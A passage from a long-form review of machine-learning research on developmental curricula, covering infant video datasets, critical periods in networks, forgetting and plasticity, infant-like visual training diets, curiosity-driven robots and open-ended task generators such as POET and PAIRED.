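| BabyView | Nouns and adjectives | 7 |
| Captioned photographs | Nouns and adjectives | 38 |

Sam's network also had only limited success with unfamiliar pictures. The first score is the exception, but it came from recognising objects like those the network had already seen many times in one home. The 2024 test also used common categories of object, while Lin and colleagues used both rare and frequent words.

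The number of homes may also matter. Sam's footage showed perhaps a few balls and one crib, and the same words recurred with the same objects. BabyView spreads its hours over 31 children, so its footage shows many more objects but repeats each one less often. Nobody has established that this explains the difference. A researcher could check by training one network on 61 hours from a single home and another on 61 hours from many homes, then giving both the same two tests.

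Some words can be learned even when the average alignment is low. If people say "ball" a few hundred times and a ball is in view on some of those occasions, the network has enough examples to learn the word, even if nearly everything else people say is unrelated to what is in view. It can learn names for common, visible things this way, but it will have little evidence about rare words, actions or grammar.

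Training on video did not improve the networks' language either. A network that had read only the BabyView transcripts scored 72.4 per cent on tests of grammar and meaning, and 71.4 after training with the video. In the caption-writing design the score fell from 58.8 to 54.6. So far standard methods haven't used video to improve language, though seeing the dog ought to help with "Look, he's got your shoe".

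Infants do it with input of roughly this quality, but they can turn to look at things, which a network trained on a fixed recording can't do. Lin and colleagues suggest that infants also have an advantage because they connect what someone says now with what happened a moment ago or is about to happen, learn from handling things, and use clues such as where a speaker is looking or pointing.

The paper also sets up a public contest whose entrants may train only on BabyView, so any improvement has to come from a better way of learning rather than from more or cleaner data. In an early attempt of this sort in 2026, Michael Frank's group at Stanford tried a new kind of model on the same infant footage and found it better at learning how objects move and what causes what, according to the second-hand account in DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish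 article based on one in *WIRED*. Learning how objects move is a different achievement from learning the words for them.

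## Does an early stage leave a lasting mark on a network?

Training a network in stages can make an ability sturdier only if the early stages have effects that later ones don't erase. Sheybani's experiment found that starting with footage from the youngest infants worked best, but it left open whether a bad start would do harm that better footage couldn't repair. Other researchers have looked for that harm directly by giving networks degraded images for part of their training.

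### Cataracts for a network

Animals have well-documented *critical periods*, early phases in which a deficit does damage that later training cannot fully repair. If a kitten grows up with one eye closed, that eye stays weak after it opens. In people, cataracts and squints that go untreated in early childhood leave about one adult in fifty with poor sight in one eye. Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes in the brain that make its connections easier or harder to alter. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether artificial networks, which have no such chemistry, also have critical periods.

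In one experiment, researchers trained networks to sort photographs of 32 × 32 pixels into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each photograph to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a varying number of passes through the data, they switched to clear photographs and trained for 160 more passes, so every network saw the clear ones equally often. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network ended up much worse than one that had never seen a blurred photograph, with up to three times the error.

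In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but started at different points in training. It did the most damage when it started around pass 30, in the middle of the phase when a healthy network improves fastest. Blur that came late did little or no harm. Kittens deprived of sight in one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages show a similar pattern.

Other deficits left no mark. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs, or with the category labels swapped, soon caught up once the researchers corrected the fault. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that noise teaches the network almost nothing, whereas blurred photographs teach it the false lesson that pictures have no fine detail. Elman's network made a similar mistake when it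 learned OR from a puzzle with one case missing.

"Permanent" in this experiment means that 160 passes did not repair the damage. The training procedure also cut the size of its steps by 3 per cent after each pass, so a network that spent 100 passes on blurred photographs began its clear ones with steps about a twentieth of the original size. The smaller steps could account for some of the damage, but when the researchers kept the steps the same size throughout, the critical period remained, though it lasted longer. It also appeared in three quite different network designs and grew more severe in deeper networks.

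### Why the damage stays

Achille and colleagues traced the damage to the way a network distributes its work among its layers. They measured how much each layer matters with a quantity called *Fisher information*, which for the whole network adds up to

tr(F) = average of ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

Here p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to label y for picture x, and the gradient ∇_w measures how that probability changes with small changes in the weights. If altering a weight hardly changes the network's answers, that weight has low Fisher information, and the network could work without it.

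This total rose steeply at first, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving, as the network shed unneeded connections. The networks were most sensitive to blur at the passes where the total was highest.

In a network trained on clear photographs, the middle layers held most of the information. Blurred photographs gave these layers little to learn from, so most of the information was in the top layers instead. It moved back to the middle layers if the blur ended early enough, but if the blur ended after the network's total information had begun to fall, the distribution hardly changed and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the fall in information causes the period to close. The distribution of information does explain why the upside-down photographs were harmless. They contain the same edges and textures as upright ones, so the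 lower layers had nothing to relearn.

### Forgetting, and forgetting how to learn

Critical periods show that early training can leave a mark, but in many networks new training erases what the network learned earlier, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first set. This happens because each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, and if none of the old examples are among them, nothing stops the step from undoing earlier learning. Shuffling avoids the problem because every batch contains a mix of examples from the whole training set, so training in stages is at a disadvantage.

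The standard remedies all have a price:

- Replay of old examples works well, but it takes storage and a great deal of computing. The Princeton networks that learned from family speech spent at least 24 of every 25 rounds of training on replay.
- A penalty can protect the weights that old lessons depend on. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind used Fisher information to find them. Their method trains on L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)², where L_new is the error on the new lesson, w_i* is the value of weight i after the old one, F_i is its Fisher information and λ sets how strong the protection is. Each lesson leaves fewer weights free for the next.
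- The network can grow new units for each lesson and leave the old ones alone, but then its size increases with the length of its education.

A network trained on a long series of tasks can also have the reverse problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which it becomes bad at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint of work that appeared in *Nature* the following year. Their network learned to tell two categories of photograph apart, then two others, and so on through thousands of tasks. Later pairs were no harder, but the network's accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

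Some units in the network came to output zero for every picture, and such a unit gets no signal to change, so it stays that way. Weights grew very large, and units that had once responded to different things became alike. A method called *continual backpropagation* kept the network learning by resetting a very small fraction of the least-used units to fresh random values throughout training. Shrinking all the weights slightly at each step also helped a good deal. But the tests scored the network only on its current task, so they don't show how much old knowledge the resets destroyed.

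*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents evidence that purely linear networks, which only compute weighted sums of their inputs, don't lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. But they can't learn anything complicated, so the paper looks for a balance between linear and nonlinear networks. No remedy yet lets a network both retain what it has learned and keep learning. Protecting old weights makes new learning harder, and resetting units makes the network forget more.

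Early experience can also harm later learning. Researchers have found this effect, which they call *primacy bias*, in reinforcement learning, where a program's own behaviour determines what it sees next. A child machine that learned from its own actions would face the same risk.

### The case for poor eyesight

Human babies start with blurry vision, much like the deficit that damaged Achille's networks. A newborn sees less sharply than an adult with 20/600 vision, who has to stand 20 feet from something most people can make out from 600. Babies' sight sharpens as they grow, and some researchers think the early blur is good for them.

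The idea comes from children born with cataracts. One child whose cataracts were removed after the age of four and a half later saw normally but had trouble recognising whole faces. The usual explanation is that the child missed a critical period for learning faces. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues proposed a different explanation. A child who first sees at four has much sharper sight than a newborn, and so misses the months of blurred vision when only the overall arrangement of a face is visible.

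They tested this by training networks to recognise faces for 500 passes. Some networks saw only sharp pictures, some saw only heavily blurred ones, and others had 250 passes of each, in either order. On test faces with every degree of blur, the network that went from blurred to sharp pictures did best overall. It also developed filters that covered larger areas of the picture, as the hypothesis predicted. Later work with colour gave a similar result. According to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, networks that moved from grey to coloured pictures coped better when the colour was later removed or altered.

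Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the face experiment and got the same results. They also added a fifth schedule that mixed blurred and sharp pictures from start to finish, and it did better than the other four. They then trained two networks on the mixture for 500 passes each, but first gave one of them 250 passes of blurred faces. The network that started with blurred faces ended up clearly worse despite having more training in total, as Achille and colleagues would have predicted.

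These tests use blur to represent distance, since a distant face covers few pixels. When Katzhendler and Weinshall used shrunken faces instead, the network trained only on sharp pictures did better at every size than the one trained on blurred pictures and then sharp ones. They also reused each network's filters on faces it had not seen and on photographs of indoor scenes. The network with the smaller filters did better on both, although recognising a room surely involves taking in a large area. They used one network design and repeated most of these comparisons only three or four times, but their results are enough to overturn the original argument. The 2018 experiment established only that a network copes better with blur if it has been trained on some blurred pictures.

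### Twenty-five years in 300 passes

A blurred phase that stops abruptly is a crude imitation of infancy. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, drew on decades of measurements of human sight, from newborns to 25-year-olds, and made a network's input improve along the same curves in three respects:

- **Sharpness.** They blurred each picture by σ = 4 × (20/600) × w ÷ (100 × x) pixels, where w is its width and x the eyesight at that age, written as a fraction. In a picture 100 pixels wide, a newborn's 20/600 gives a blur of 4 pixels and an adult's 20/20 gives 0.13.
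- **Contrast.** Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The procedure removed the patterns too weak for someone of that age to detect, and the cut-off fell as the network "aged".
- **Colour.** Each picture was a blend of its grey and coloured versions, with more colour at each age.

Their main measure was *shape bias*. Networks trained on photographs tend to recognise things by texture, which is one reason they fail when rain or noise disturbs the surface. Each test picture combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The score is the fraction of answers that follow the shape, out of those that follow either shape or texture. Adults score about 0.96, four-year-olds 0.90, and most networks between 0.2 and 0.4.

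The standard network was ResNet-50, a common design with about 25 million weights, trained for 300 passes on 1.5 million photographs. With ordinary training it scored 0.34 for reliance on shape and classified 63.0 per cent of new photographs correctly. Three versions of the infant diet differed mainly in how many months of development each pass simulated. At four months per pass, the network scored 0.70 and its accuracy rose slightly, to 65.0 per cent. At two months per pass, it scored 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. At one month per pass, it scored 0.90, which is within the human range. Lu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more reliance on shape lowers accuracy.

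The fastest version is the best evidence in these studies that an early stage can leave a lasting mark. Its network ages four months per pass, so it reaches age 25 after 75 passes. Assuming its sight stayed adult from then on, it spent the other 225 passes on nearly perfect pictures. It still relied on shape twice as much as the control.

By training networks with only some of the three changes, the researchers found that contrast did most of the work:

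| What improved during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

This may explain why the earlier work on blur alone found so little. Weak patterns are mostly texture, even when they are broad, and blurring does not remove the broad ones.

The two-months-per-pass network also coped better with badly degraded pictures. It was about twice as accurate as the control on pictures degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on those with faults such as heavy compression. It also held up better against *adversarial attacks*, tiny changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. Against the strongest version of one standard attack, it got 39 per cent right and the control got 11 per cent. But the test was mild, because the attack changed each pixel by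 at most a thousandth of the range from black to white, about a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file.

### Against much larger models

Lu and colleagues compared their networks with far larger ones on pictures in which a scene, such as a city or a forest, forms the outline of an object. The slowest-growing version named the hidden object 36.2 per cent of the time. A large standard vision network scored 17.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 15.2. The fastest-growing version, which lost no accuracy, scored 16.4, so it had no advantage on this test.

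The chatbots were at some disadvantage. According to the paper's methods section, they were instructed to choose one of a thousand labels for the picture, with no mention of hidden shapes, so a model that answered with the scene was following its instructions. Both chatbots are also well out of date.

Scale alone can also produce a strong shape bias. In 2023 Google researchers reported a shape-bias score of 0.87 for ViT-22B, a vision network with 22 billion weights trained on about four billion pictures. A network trained on the infant diet reached the same level with roughly a thousandth of the weights and less than a thousandth of the pictures, though ViT-22B is much better at recognising things in general.

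Lu's team found similar gains with three collections of photographs, with eight other network designs and when training without labels, though they trained only one network for most of the comparisons. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2026) is the closest thing to independent support. Cai, Lin and colleagues trained networks on videos of objects, with the footage going from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp and the frames in their natural order. Networks that started this way before standard training did better than networks that had only standard training.

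### Would shuffled blur do as well?

Developers also routinely blur training pictures or remove their colour as a form of *augmentation*, which means altering pictures at random to make the training data more varied. If augmentation gives the same benefits, the childlike order adds no benefit of its own.

Augmentation with blurred pictures teaches a network to cope with blur at least as well as a staged schedule does. Katzhendler and Weinshall's mixture beat every staged schedule. The benefit of staging can also fade: *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that Avberšek and colleagues' networks, which went from coarse to fine pictures, kept their advantage only if blurred pictures stayed in the training data. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* reports that Hojin Jang and Frank Tong chose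 a blur of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels at random for each picture, and their networks became more robust to noise.

The order does seem to matter for shape bias. Lu and colleagues' control network still scored 0.34 with ordinary augmentation, including random blur and greying. Another network, trained on the same range of infant and adult sight in scrambled order, relied on shape less than the one trained in sequence. But their procedure sets one age for each whole pass through the data, so the scrambled network probably trained on newborn sight in one pass and adult sight in the next, and may have been repeatedly forgetting and relearning. Drawing a new age for each picture would be a fairer test of augmentation. Repainting photographs with random textures, a stronger kind of augmentation, also gives a high shape bias, but a network trained that way found only 14.3 per cent of the hidden objects.

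Whether an early stage helps or harms a network probably depends on what the early pictures leave out. Achille's blur removed detail that the network needed for its final task and kept it out until the middle layers could no longer adapt. The infant diet mainly removes texture, an easy but unreliable clue, and brings it back gradually. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that poor input helps only by keeping such clues from becoming too reliable early in learning. Even a helpful start does harm if it goes on too long, as when the slower-growing networks lost accuracy.

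Lu and colleagues point out that a baby could not use augmentation, because its sight can't alternate between poor and perfect. It can manage with poor sight for a while because its parents look after it. A developer can use either augmentation or the infant diet. The diet is easy to try, since it changes only the pictures and took less than a quarter of the computing time of training against adversarial attacks.

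## Can curiosity take the place of a syllabus?

Lu and colleagues decided how fast their network's sight should sharpen, and people also wrote most of the curricula for text, but babies decide a good deal for themselves. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that it is very hard to get an infant to play with a toy an adult has chosen if there are keys or a magazine within reach. They saw a lesson for engineers, since a robot that kept learning all its life would need thousands of tasks, and somebody would have to write easier versions and a reward for each one. People also guess badly at what a robot will find easy.

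Their alternative was *intrinsic motivation*, a reward that the learner gives itself for exploring. An extrinsic reward, by contrast, comes from outside, such as points for finishing a task. A program can add the two:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

where β sets how much curiosity counts. The hard part is deciding what the program should be curious about.

### Error, novelty and progress

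Suppose a robot can choose among three activities and tries to predict what will happen in each. Its prediction error runs from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong). Activity A is watching an untuned television, B is rolling a ball, and C is pushing a wall that never moves.

| Activity | Error at first | Error after practice | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: television | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B: ball | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
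| C: wall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

One version of curiosity rewards a robot for *prediction error*. This works well if the robot can learn everything around it, since a large error then marks something it doesn't know yet. But if the robot can choose to watch static, it will watch forever, because static stays unpredictable. This noise trap happens in practice. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the learner change the channel, which drastically slowed its progress through the maze. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

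A second version rewards *novelty*, for example with 1/√N for a situation the robot has met N times before. If the program counts activities, the robot divides its time equally among the three and wastes two-thirds of it. If it counts pictures, the robot again keeps watching the television, because every burst of static is new.

The third version rewards *learning progress*, or how fast the error on an activity is falling. The robot chooses B, the only activity where its error falls, and moves on when the error levels off at 0.2.

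Learning progress has its own difficulties. An error that doesn't fall may mean that the activity is unpredictable noise, or only that the learner isn't ready for it. Juggling would seem like noise to a robot that can't yet catch, so the robot has to retry such activities now and then. It also has to measure its progress on each activity separately. If it switches from watching television to pushing the wall, its error drops from 0.9 to 0.05 although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for that drop would keep switching between activities and never practise any of them.

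### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues dealt with the second difficulty by having the robot sort its experience into regions, each with its own record of errors. At the start there is one region. When a region has collected about 250 experiences, the program splits it in two, at the sensor or motor setting that makes the outcomes within each half most alike. The learning progress of a region is

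progress = mean error 15 tries ago − mean error now

with each mean taken over about 25 tries, to smooth out luck. Before every move the robot considers a list of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the action whose region has shown the most progress. In the usual setting it ignores all this about a third of the time and acts at random, which gives neglected activities another chance.

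They first tried it in simulation, on a two-wheeled robot that could make sounds at a toy. In one range of pitch the toy moved at random. In another it jumped to the robot, so its distance was always about zero. In a third it stood still, and its distance depended on how the robot drove. After some 250 random moves the robot concentrated on the jumping toy, then on the still one, and rarely chose the range where the toy moved at random. Over 100 runs it learned the third range about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. The robot that acted at random was ahead early on, because the curious one was still practicing with the jumping toy, which was easier.

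For the Playground Experiment they put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, swing a leg to bash things, and crouch and bite. Five numbers described any action. Three yes-or-no sensors reported whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In the run they describe in detail, it went through these stages:

1. It acted at random.
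2. It only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions, also mostly at nothing.
5. It looked around one toy, which came in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy that could be bitten.
7. It bashed the toy that would swing.

Nobody had programmed this sequence or rewarded the robot for biting or bashing anything, but the designers had chosen a great deal. They gave the robot built-in movements and put tags on the toys so that it could recognise them. They also made it wait after each action until the toys were still, so the result never depended on its earlier actions. Their choices influenced even the order of the stages, since the robot took up looking, which has two adjustable settings, then biting, which has three, and then bashing, which has four.

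The order also varied. A run took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot went through the whole sequence, from looking to aimless and then well-aimed biting and bashing, in 34 per cent of runs. It reached a period of reliable biting in every run and of reliable bashing in 78 per cent. They compare this variation with that among infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit. They compared progress-seeking with random and error-seeking behaviour only on the two-wheeled robot, so we can't tell from the play-mat experiment which kind of curiosity produces stages.

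In 2017 Tambet Matiisen and colleagues tested whether an order based on the learner's own progress could be as good as a teacher's. They used two tasks, adding long numbers and finding a way through mazes in the game Minecraft. A program chose each exercise from a list, preferring those on which the learner's score was changing fastest, whether it was improving or getting worse through forgetting. This worked as well as carefully hand-made curricula, or better. It is the most direct evidence that learning progress can replace the order of a syllabus, though people still wrote the exercises.

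### Sixty thousand trials in Okinawa

Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) applied curiosity to a harder task, learning to follow spoken-style commands. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in July 2026) describes a simulated robot like a small truck crane. Its commands, such as "push left blue cone", combined six verbs, six colours and five objects to make 180 sentences. The robot practised on 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

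At each step the robot's reward was

task reward + η × D_KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] + α × H

Here p(z) is the robot's estimate of its situation before it senses the result of an action, and q(z) is its estimate afterwards. D_KL, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is large when the result changes the estimate a lot. H rewards varied movement, and η and α are weights. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, reported that the robots earned points when their predictions were wrong, but the middle term rewards *information gain*, a surprise that changes the estimate. In a 2024 paper, the same researchers argue that such a reward protects a robot from noise. The crane's world contained nothing like an untuned television, so this experiment didn't test that claim.

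After 60,000 trials, robots with the curiosity reward carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands they hadn't practised, and robots without it carried out 41 per cent. Each figure is an average over ten robots. After 120,000 trials, the robots without the reward reached 80.8 per cent. So curiosity made the robots learn about twice as fast, but longer practice gave them almost the same ability without it.

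A second voice helped the robots too, by naming what a robot had just done whenever it achieved a possible goal, even by accident. The robots that were also curious about this voice did best. This was more like a child learning with a talkative parent than a child exploring alone. The range of commands mattered at least as much as curiosity. When the vocabulary had only 48 sentences, curious robots that practised on 16 of them managed 29 per cent of the rest, a smaller share than incurious robots managed with the full vocabulary.

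Curiosity didn't produce much of a syllabus here. Tinker and colleagues had expected simple actions to come before complex ones, but only pushing left and right came clearly later, while the other four developed at about the same speed. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* puts more emphasis on the play-like behaviour halfway through training, when robots knocked things over without being asked. This plausibly helped, but the researchers didn't test it by stopping some robots from playing.

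Another experiment swapped the meanings of two commands for ten curious robots. A robot told to watch the magenta pillar earned its reward for going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten did fairly well at first, then got worse, then recovered to a higher level than before. Children similarly say "went", later switch to "goed", and finally return to "went". When the two commands kept their ordinary meanings, all ten robots improved steadily.

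The robots' internal codes suggest why. Halfway through training, one robot's code for the swapped "watch" command was grouped with the codes for its other "watch" commands, but by the end it had moved to the "be near" group. So the robot had first learned the general rule, applied it too widely, and then learned the exception. Not every robot learned the exception. Final success on the swapped commands averaged 51 per cent and ranged from 5 to 90.

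We can learn little about curiosity from this dip, though. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland reported a similar dip in a network that learned English past tenses and had no curiosity. The dip seems to come from learning a rule after memorising some examples, whatever prompts the learner to practise.

### Do infants look where they learn?

If infants do choose by learning progress, that would suggest the rule works in a world as messy as theirs. Researchers usually study the question by measuring how long infants look at things. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, infants watched sequences of events while a statistical model calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal observer. The infants tended to look away when events became too predictable or too surprising.

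This fits learning progress, but it also fits a simple preference for moderate difficulty. The two differ in a case like a loaded die, which stays moderately predictable forever but has nothing more to teach once you know the odds. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* makes the related point that an infant drawn only to surprise could get stuck on something random, such as the pattern of raindrops.

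In 2020 Francesco Poli and colleagues ran a better test, with eight-month-olds, that separated the explanations. They found that progress in learning the pattern helped to predict how long the infants kept watching, even after accounting for how surprising each picture was. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* used sequences in which the useful information came early, and concluded that infants learned to give less weight to what came later. In both studies the researchers calculated the progress of an ideal learner, which may differ from the infants' own.

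Looking longer doesn't necessarily mean learning more. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* found that infants did not learn new words any better when they controlled which object they saw next. This may be because the infants never realised they were in control, a possibility raised in the paper. Still, this result bears most directly on whether choosing your own lessons helps, and it doesn't favour curiosity.

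Older children may seek variety and control as well as information. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game much like Minecraft. Children's progress through the game correlated more strongly with variety (how many different situations they reached) and with control over the world than with information gain. These correlations may simply reflect progress, since a child who gets further in a game will naturally have seen more of it and have more control over it.

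### Learners that set their own goals

The robot dog chose actions. An *autotelic* agent chooses goals, such as "put the cube on the shelf", and then practises until it can achieve them. Learning progress on a goal is then the change in its success rate. In 2019 Cédric Colas and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm this way, choosing a type of goal i with probability

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP_i| ÷ Σ_j |LP_j|

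where LP_i is the recent change in success on that type, N is the number of types, and ε is the share of choices made at random. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a skill the arm has begun to forget attracts practice again.

Choosing goals by measured progress works for a handful of types of goal. Measuring progress becomes the main problem when the agent can set itself any goal it can put into words. Estimating a success rate of about 50 per cent to within 10 points takes about 100 attempts, and measuring progress takes two such estimates. For 20,000 goals that makes four million attempts, and the early estimates are out of date by the end. Grouping the goals reduces the number of attempts, but a bad grouping can hide progress. If a group contains a few goals the agent is just learning and many that are impossible, the group's average success rate barely changes.

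*MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that estimates its own learning progress across a large set of written goals. The model learns to predict its chance of success at each goal, and the agent estimates progress by comparing that prediction with the one an earlier version of the model would have made. Because the model treats similar sentences alike, practice at growing carrots also changes its prediction for growing potatoes, which the agent may never have tried. In the published tests, MAGELLAN was the only method that mastered all the goals. But the model had learned that carrots are like potatoes during pretraining, so the agent's curiosity depended on bulk training.

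A language model can also write its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model invent small programming problems and then try to solve them. The reward for inventing a problem was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, or zero if they all failed, so the highest rewards went to problems that were hard but just possible. This rewards difficulty rather than progress, and the model would keep getting rewarded for a problem it solved only by luck. *Absolute Zero* avoids the most obvious form of the noise trap by rejecting programs whose output changes from one run to the next.

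*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) defines metacognitive learning as knowing one's abilities, planning what to learn and checking how it went, whether the agent or a human-programmed mechanism does this. The robot dog relied on a human-programmed mechanism. It chose what to practise, but Oudeyer and colleagues had decided that it should seek activities in which its error was falling, and it could not adopt a different goal. It could also choose only among the activities that its mat and its movements allowed. However curious it was, it would never have learned to walk, because its program contained no way to move its legs for walking. Such limits are one reason other researchers have built programs that generate new environments.

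## Can the training world grow harder as the learner improves?

The robot dog could learn something from almost any activity because it rewarded itself. An agent that depends on outside rewards may never earn one in most tasks. Like the reasoning models, it learns little from tasks it always fails or always completes. It therefore needs tasks near the limit of its ability, and that limit rises as it improves.

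A curriculum that a person writes in advance can't keep up with an improving learner for long. An *open-ended environment* is a training world that keeps producing new tasks suited to the learner's present ability. The program that runs it needs a source of new tasks and a way to tell, without asking a person, which ones would help the learner improve.

### Obstacle courses that have offspring

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had a program invent obstacle courses while it trained walkers to cross them. Each walker is a simulated two-legged body in two dimensions. A network with about 2,800 weights controls its four joints, using their angles and the distance to the ground ahead as input. Five settings describe a course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground. The walker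 earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes new courses by copying existing ones and changing some settings at random. Only a course whose walker scores at least 200 can have offspring. POET keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and it favours courses unlike the earlier ones. When it has too many, it drops the oldest.
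2. It trains each walker on its own course, by testing 512 slightly altered copies of the network and moving the weights towards the copies that scored well.
3. It tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The third step can rescue a walker that has settled into a bad habit. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved that upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached 349 points with further training. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

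Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers could learn the hardest courses directly by training new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had invented and solved. In five attempts at each course, the best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop before the first dangerous obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling.

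The POET team also tried a more conventional curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually raised the settings towards those of the target course. This often worked on the easiest of three difficulty levels but fell well short on the two harder ones. When they ran POET without letting walkers change courses, it solved no courses at the hardest level.

This is good evidence that a walker needs intermediate courses, but weaker evidence that POET is the best way to find them. The targets were all courses that POET had already solved, which favours POET, and Wang and colleagues say that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. They gave the conventional curriculum as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its direct ancestors, which leaves out the steps POET used on all the other courses.

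Wang and colleagues also point out that the difficulty "can eventually 'max out'", because each setting has an upper limit and the walker's body never changes. *Enhanced POET* (2020) addressed the limit on settings by using a small network to generate the ground, so that courses could take almost any shape. The original program eventually stopped creating and solving new courses, while the enhanced one was still doing so when its run ended.

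### Paying for the gap between two agents

POET relies on hand-set thresholds, such as the scores of 50 and 300, and uses a lot of computing on courses it then discards. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaced the thresholds with a reward for the program that builds the levels. The levels were grid mazes in which an agent that sees only nearby squares has to find a goal.

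The obvious reward for the builder would be the learner's failure, but then it learns to wall off the goal. Placing the blocks at random isn't much better, since random blocks rarely form anything like a maze. The method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the builder with the difference between the two agents' scores:

| Level | Second agent's score | Learner's score | Builder's reward |
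|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but possible | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second agent also trains to make the gap as large as possible, and the learner trains to close it. Decision theorists call such a gap *regret*, the difference between what someone got and what they could have got. Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret if none of the three networks can do better by changing alone, and the builder and second agent can't do better by changing together. Training may never reach that point.

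PAIRED also favours levels that are only just too hard for the learner. An agent that reaches the goal sooner scores more, so the second agent might get 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one. If the learner fails in both, the builder gets a higher reward for the short one. Once the learner can solve short mazes, the builder is rewarded only for longer ones.

The researchers then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. The learner trained with PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts and Maze in 18 per cent. A learner whose builder was rewarded when it failed solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of attempts and never solved Maze, and one trained on random levels solved neither. The success rates are low and each comes from 50 attempts, but they are a fairly good test of robustness because no learner had trained on anything designed by a person.

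In PAIRED, the builder gets no reward for a level that defeats both agents, even if the level can be solved. The reward also disappears if the two agents learn the same skills at the same pace. In 2021 Minqi Jiang and colleagues got better results by generating levels at random and replaying those with the largest estimated regret. So a program may not need to learn how to design good levels if it can recognise them.

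### Billions of games

DeepMind used the same approach, random generation followed by selection, on a far larger scale. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. Goals in XLand combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, who tries to stay out of sight. An agent knows its goal but doesn't observe its reward, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

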